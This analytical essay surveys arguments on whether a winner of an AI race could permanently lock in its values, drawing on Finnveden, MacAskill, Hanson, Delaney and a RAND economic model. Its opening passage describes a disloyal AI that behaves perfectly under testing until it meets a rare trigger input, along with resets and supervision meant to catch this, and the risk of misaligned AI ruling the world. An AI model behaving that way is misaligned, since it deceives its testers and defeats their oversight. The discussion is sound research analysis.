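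A victor might find it easier to align AI with its values than today's developers do. Today's developers have competitors and customers, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant institution could ban rival AI and spend as long as it liked on slow, expensive methods. It could make do with human-level systems. It might also accept systems that only roughly shared its values, since human successors would share them imperfectly too. And it could test each system in many simulated crises before trusting it.

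Tests might not detect every fault. A disloyal system could behave perfectly until it saw an input that is easy to recognise but practically impossible for testers to produce, such as the factors of certain enormous numbers. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising any system that meets such an input and examining its internal computations, but they are unsure how well anyone will be able to understand them.

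Even a system that started out loyal might change. If its values were tied to its knowledge and habits, as people's seem to be, anything it learned could change its values. Finnveden and colleagues propose resetting systems often to a state that the institution has already tested. Frequent resets suit short tasks better than work that requires years of accumulated knowledge. For that work, the institution would have to rely on supervisors that know less than the system.

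If the victor failed to control its AI systems, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI ruling the world would be more likely than a return to the old historical pattern. The human victor's influence would then end within years, but the AI systems' influence might last.

### Whether a victor would want permanence

Many rulers have tried to make their beliefs permanent. MacAskill mentions Mary I of England, who had Protestants burned at the stake, and Elizabeth I, who outlawed the Catholic Mass a few years later. Mary failed because she died and Elizabeth, her successor, disagreed with her.

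A victor might also end up with permanent control while trying only to stay safe. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to speed up technological and political change so much that rulers might have to make society far more stable just to live out their natural lifespans. Once they had set up surveillance and checks on important AI systems, extending their control might take little more effort. MacAskill adds that indefinite lifespans would give even selfish rulers a reason to care about the distant future.

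However, people can want to stay in power without wanting to make their goals permanent. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to create an institution whose goals they could not later change. China's Communist Party has kept its monopoly on power since 1949 but has abandoned collective farming, and an immortal party might keep revising its programme for as long as it ruled.

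Karnofsky argues that time favours lock-in anyway, because an open society has to keep choosing to stay open, while a few years under rulers who want lock-in could close it permanently. Even a 1% chance of this per century would add up to a 63% chance over 10,000 years. But the argument assumes that lock-in cannot be undone, which is the point in dispute. If locked-in societies sometimes opened up again, the world could move back and forth between openness and lock-in.

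### How confident the authors are

Karnofsky says he is "far from confident" in his reasoning about lock-in and calls it one of the less developed parts of his argument. MacAskill is not confident that the events he describes will happen, but he expects the variance in the future's value to shrink by about a third this century. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking control from people.

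Finnveden and colleagues think their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption are solid. They are less certain that AI systems could acquire the right goals and keep them. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. An overlooked cause with even a tiny chance each year of ending the lock-in would probably end it eventually.

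They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside an encounter with aliens, and put the chance at no less than 20%. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve this by giving up economic growth and new technology.

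## Whether the winner's values would still fade after an AI victory

Sceptics of lock-in have several reasons to expect an AI victor's values to fade. The economist Robin Hanson thinks competition and decay would keep changing what people and machines value. Other writers expect rulers who have nothing left to fear to become gentler or wiser, so it might matter little who had won. Some also argue on economic grounds that rivals would catch up before anyone won outright.

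These arguments partly conflict. If values never settle, different winners' values will not converge, and if rivals catch up, there will be no decisive victor.

### Competition and drift

*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson's 2022 review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, distinguishes two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values could take over the world and forbid any deviation, or competition among many groups could continue until the fittest values became the most common.

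Hanson argues that immortality would not be enough for an AI to take over or to keep its values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software never dies of old age, yet programmers keep changing what it does. Hanson also doubts that an AGI's values would be stored in a separate module that learning didn't change. He thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios comes close to producing permanent control. In that scenario, a single AI quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity, which he considers unlikely.

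History supports Hanson on organisations. The Catholic Church reversed its teaching on religious freedom, and China's Communist Party gave up collective farming. But in both cases new people had taken over an old organisation. A victor could restore AI officials from a tested copy, which is impossible with human officials. Hanson's point that people change their minds within a single lifetime is harder to answer, because an AI that keeps learning might do the same.

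A victor could keep a society close to its values without stopping drift completely. Suppose the society's values start out matching the victor's and move one point up or down at random in each generation. After 100 generations they will typically be about 10 points from where they started, and after 10,000 about 100 points. If AI systems with the victor's values pull society a tenth of the way back in each generation, the typical distance stays at about 2.3 points, however long the drift continues. If competition also pushed values half a point in the same direction every generation, their average distance from the victor's in that direction would level off at about five points.

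*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds a similar effect in a mathematical model of AI users. Values set by the developer kept pulling users toward a common centre and made subcultures less distinct, even when users had little influence on one another. The paper warns that this could slow the evolution of society as a whole.

Such a pull preserves the victor's values only if the AI systems have those values and keep them. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated societies of language-model characters who talked to one another repeatedly. By the stricter of two measures, only 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o moved away from the values they had shown in their first two conversations, compared with 6.4% for the least stable model. But the overall spread of values differed from what the researchers had intended. Many characters meant to balance concern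 for survival with concern for self-expression leaned towards survival. The measure of drift could not detect change that had happened by the second conversation.

A victor's AI systems might therefore keep values that were slightly wrong from the start. Chatbot role-play is weak evidence about systems that a victor had built to preserve its values, but it shows why testing only for drift would not be enough.

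*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to Hanson's second route, in which nobody is in charge. It models 512 users who each choose an AI assistant and give it a general attitude. Less successful users imitate more successful ones. Under moderate selection and some random variation, the population never settled on a single strategy but kept fluctuating around a state to which it tended to return. Values can therefore keep changing within a limited range, and competition may determine where they end up, whatever the early leaders wanted.

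Competition of this kind matters most when power is divided. Hanson agrees that a central power could stabilise values. MacAskill would like humanity to spend a long time, perhaps centuries, debating what is good before it does anything irreversible, and he suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson's main complaint about these proposals is that institutions strong enough to limit competition in this way could cause the lock-in MacAskill wants to prevent.

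Hanson adds that a power that dominated Earth would still have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. This is an objection to permanent lock-in, but lock-in could still last hundreds of millions of years.

Space might also divide a victor's own territory. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* argues that one culture could dominate a single star system but could not stay in close enough contact with other systems to stop them from diverging. A message to the nearest star and its reply would take more than eight years, and an exchange across the Milky Way would take about 200,000 years. Britain lost its American colonies even though a ship could cross the Atlantic in a couple of months. Identical AI overseers might not need instructions from home, but if they began to interpret their goals differently, nobody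 could correct them quickly.

### Whether a world government would decay

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson asks whether a world government would decay from within. His clearest example is software. Programmers add features and adapt a system to new hardware and new customers, and each change ties together parts that used to be separate. The system becomes harder to change, and eventually someone writes a new one from scratch. Legal systems also grow more complicated and harder to change. Older firms grow more slowly, and industries with very few firms produce less innovation. Hanson adds that without outside competition, politicians have more freedom to fight one another, enrich themselves and suppress dissent.

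He presents this as a question and does not claim to have proved that world government would rot. Life on Earth as a whole has kept innovating even though individual organisms die, and he wonders whether a very simple, modular government might decay less.

The historical record gives Hanson some support. In a study he later added to his post, Scheffer and colleagues found that a state's risk of ending rises for about two centuries after it forms. The Qin dynasty fell to its own subjects after it had conquered all its rivals.

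But rot in Hanson's sense is mainly a loss of flexibility, and a rigid government may keep its founders' values longer than a flexible one. He cites research finding that a firm's risk of dying does not depend on its age, so firms can slow down without becoming more fragile. Old software disappears because someone replaces it. If a world government had a loyal automated army and no rivals, there might be nobody to replace it, however badly it worked. Software also decays largely because the hardware and customers around it change, and a victor could slow such change by restricting new technology.

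Parts of a system can also survive its decay. Hanson's own example is Roman law, which the emperor Justinian had scholars reorganise in the 530s. Napoleon's lawyers drew on it nearly 1,300 years later, long after the empire had gone.

The remaining danger is that a rigid government might cope with ordinary problems for thousands of years and then fail suddenly when it met one it could not adapt to. If it ruled the whole world, there would be no healthier society elsewhere to take over. Hanson has since written in *Directed Culture Trials* that civilisations may keep falling and rising unless they find ways to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation. A collapse could end a victor's influence more thoroughly than gradual drift, so a world government would have to make such collapses extremely rare.

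### Whether secure rulers would relax

In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, Oscar Delaney (writing as OscarD, 2025) considers whether China's Communist Party (CCP) might become less repressive after winning. He points out that rulers need harsh repression only if they are afraid of losing power. If everyone knew that superintelligent AI had made rebellion impossible, the party might tolerate protest and criticism. Tiny drones could stop anyone who attempted serious violence, so the police would have less reason to control what people thought.

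He gives two objections to his own argument. Authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when firmly in power, and freedom of speech is worth less if it cannot change anything. He still tentatively expects somewhat more personal freedom than people in China have today.

Taiwan is a better historical case for him than most. The Kuomintang, the party that lost the Chinese civil war, ruled the island under martial law from 1949 to 1987 and then allowed free elections. But its leader, Chiang Kai-shek, had died in 1975, and the government depended on American support. Mao's Cultural Revolution is a counterexample. Mao had ruled for 17 years when he launched it, and many of its targets were senior members of his own party. A ruler protected by AI might fear his colleagues less than Mao did, but Mao also seems to have wanted to remake Chinese society, and safety would not remove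 that motive.

If the winner relaxes his rule, his values have not necessarily faded. He might still want the same things but tolerate critics because they no longer threaten his plans.

### Whether different winners would reach the same values

Rulers might come to want something different if superintelligent advisers helped them think. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts expected even a global dictator to have a good chance of bringing about an excellent future. These readers thought that, under the right conditions, the dictator would discover what was truly valuable and then pursue it. If that were true of every likely winner, it would matter much less who won.

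Much moral disagreement seems to come from disagreement about facts. Two people may differ over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better AI might settle which of them is right about the consequences. Values have also moved in a liberal direction in many countries over the last few centuries, and even most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people agree mostly about things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. As technology makes these plentiful, people will have to decide what they want them for. A life designed to maximize pleasure might have almost nothing in common with one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible.

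They compare moral reflection to a walk. People who set out from the same spot must still be close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after 100 miles. If two people's directions differ by one degree, they are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. If good reasoning leads everyone towards the same moral truth, people's values could converge even after drifting far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that people could start from different values, trust different methods of reflection and reach different conclusions without making a factual or logical mistake. People might also modify their own minds or consult AI advisers with different training. A ruler who wants his nation to prosper, but has no wish to do whatever is best, may have no reason to act on what he learns about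 morality.

History provides less evidence that reflection makes values converge than it first seems to. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Germany and Japan adopted democracy after losing a war. Britain pressed many countries to end the slave trade. These changes were deep, but they depended on outside pressure that a decisive victor would not face. Reflection may have helped people accept the results, though how much is hard to measure.

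### Whether an AI lead would last long enough

Earlier technological leads have often been short. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. If AGI spread as quickly, the leader's advantage might shrink before the leader could impose anything on the rest of the world.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled when one economic bloc's lead in AGI over another would shrink and when it would grow. The lead shrinks as the follower copies the leader's technology and makes its own investments. But it can also grow, because better AI is easier to put to use, using it teaches the leader how to improve it, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

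In the simplest version, let λₓ be the yearly rate at which the gap in AI quality would change by itself, and λ_z the same rate for the gap in how widely each bloc uses AI. Both rates are negative if rivals tend to catch up. Let β be the effect of wider use on quality, and ρ the effect of quality on use. The lead dies away only if

λₓ + λ_z < 0 and λₓλ_z > βρ

If both gaps would shrink by about 20% a year, the product on the left is 0.04. When β and ρ are both 0.1, the feedback is only 0.01, so the follower catches up, but when both are 0.3, the feedback is 0.09 and the lead grows.

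Nobody knows the model's true parameter values, so Sytsma ran it 4,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges. The two blocs converged in about 21% of the runs. In about 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In 96% of those runs, λₓ was positive, meaning a lead in AI quality was self-reinforcing.

These shares depend heavily on the ranges. Sytsma drew λₓ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs should have had a positive value, and in his model every such lead keeps growing. Of the roughly 1,500 remaining runs, which had no self-reinforcing progress, more than half converged and only 82 produced a hundredfold gap. The upper end of the range assumes that only the leader automates AI research and that it keeps a quarter of the resulting speed-up despite copying. Someone who expects AI to spread quickly would reject that assumption.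 The model shows what the disagreement depends on but can't settle it, and Sytsma says that his results are not forecasts.

He also says that this kind of economic dominance need not be permanent and would not by itself let the leader coerce anyone, though in his introduction he describes falling behind as "essentially permanent". His model assumes that AI systems do what their owners want.

A temporary lead can have permanent effects if it lasts long enough for the leader to secure its position. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, but another leader might have. The follower could also have little time to respond. Where progress was self-reinforcing, a hundredfold income gap took about ten years to develop on average. When Sytsma tested what happened if the follower tried to hold the leader back once the gap had reached fivefold,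 the strongest measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 12% of the cases with self-reinforcing progress and 93% of the others.

If rivals did catch up, no single winner's values would spread across the world, but each country could still use AI to lock in its own. MacAskill argues that values locked in within one country could last indefinitely if that country kept a stable share of global power. Several ideologies might then coexist permanently.

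### Fading is not the same as improvement

If a cruel victor's values faded, better ones would not necessarily replace them. Competition favours values that help their holders survive and multiply, and drift is random. Both could erode a generous victor's influence just as easily.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give factory farming as an example of how things can get worse. It did not exist in 1900, and no conqueror ordered it, but by 2025 factory farms were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. People who think animal suffering matters little will not see this as moral decline, but those who think it matters a great deal have to accept that a society can become much crueller while becoming more democratic.

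They also point out that slavery and other injustices ended partly because the victims protested and organised. Future societies may design digital minds that never complain, even about treatment that is bad for them. If a victor came to care less about such minds, the minds might do nothing to restore that concern.

### Whether an American or Chinese winner's character would last

People who debate whether America or China should win the AI race often assume that the winner would keep its present character. Delaney thinks that even if China's ruling party relaxed, power would stay with one or a few leaders, and the country would not become a liberal democracy. He attributes this to the party's institutions more than to Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and is a democracy. He prefers an American lead, partly because he thinks liberal societies are better at taking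 new moral ideas seriously.

Wei Dai, a commenter on the essay, replied that the Western model of government may not survive AGI, wherever it arrives first. The economics of AGI could concentrate power, and Western subcultures might break away to form self-sufficient communities or space colonies with their own rules. Dai also expects the economy to consist largely of copies of a central AGI, or of systems that share its values, because that would waste the least effort. That would leave much less of the pluralism that Delaney values. Dai may slightly prefer a Chinese-dominated future but considers both possibilities "incredibly risky".

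Chaney's account of slave armies, which let medieval rulers govern without relying on local landowners, gives one reason to take the first of these worries seriously. If automated soldiers and workers let an American government stop relying on its citizens, democracy would lose one of its practical supports, though the constitution might still hold.

In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter suggests that AGI could change ordinary Americans' economic position so much that the country would adopt some kind of socialism with a universal basic income and only pay lip service to capitalism. The commenter compares this to China after Mao, which adopted much of capitalism while paying lip service to socialism. In the commenter's view, elections would give America a couple of chances to change direction before the long-term future was locked in,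 whereas China might not get them.

That argument is about change before lock-in, and it gives no reason to expect the winner's values to keep changing once its position is secure. If it is right, nobody can infer what an American victory would preserve from what the American government wants today. More elections would give voters more chances both to correct mistakes and to make them.

China's change after Mao is also a poor model for that later period, because it began with his death. Within a month of Mao's death in September 1976, his successor had arrested Mao's closest radical allies. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had twice removed from power, was leading the country by the end of 1978. If Mao had been ageless and had kept control of the army, Deng might never have come to lead China.

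Foreign examples mattered too. In 1978 a Chinese delegation toured western Europe, and Deng visited Japan and Singapore and saw how far ahead they were. Shenzhen, one of the first zones China opened to foreign investment, was just across the border from Hong Kong. After a decisive AI victory, there might be no richer country to serve as an example.

The programme's failures at home were another cause, and victory would not automatically prevent such failures. Mao's communes had contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions, and in 1978 some farmers secretly divided their collective land among their households. An AI adviser might also tell a ruler what a foreign visit would have shown him. But Delaney expects superintelligent planning to avoid disasters on the scale of Mao's, and a ruler whose plans worked tolerably well would have less reason to abandon them.

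The Chinese Communist Party kept its monopoly on power even though a leader's death, foreign examples and failure at home all pushed it to change. In 1989 Deng Xiaoping approved using the army against protesters who wanted political reform.
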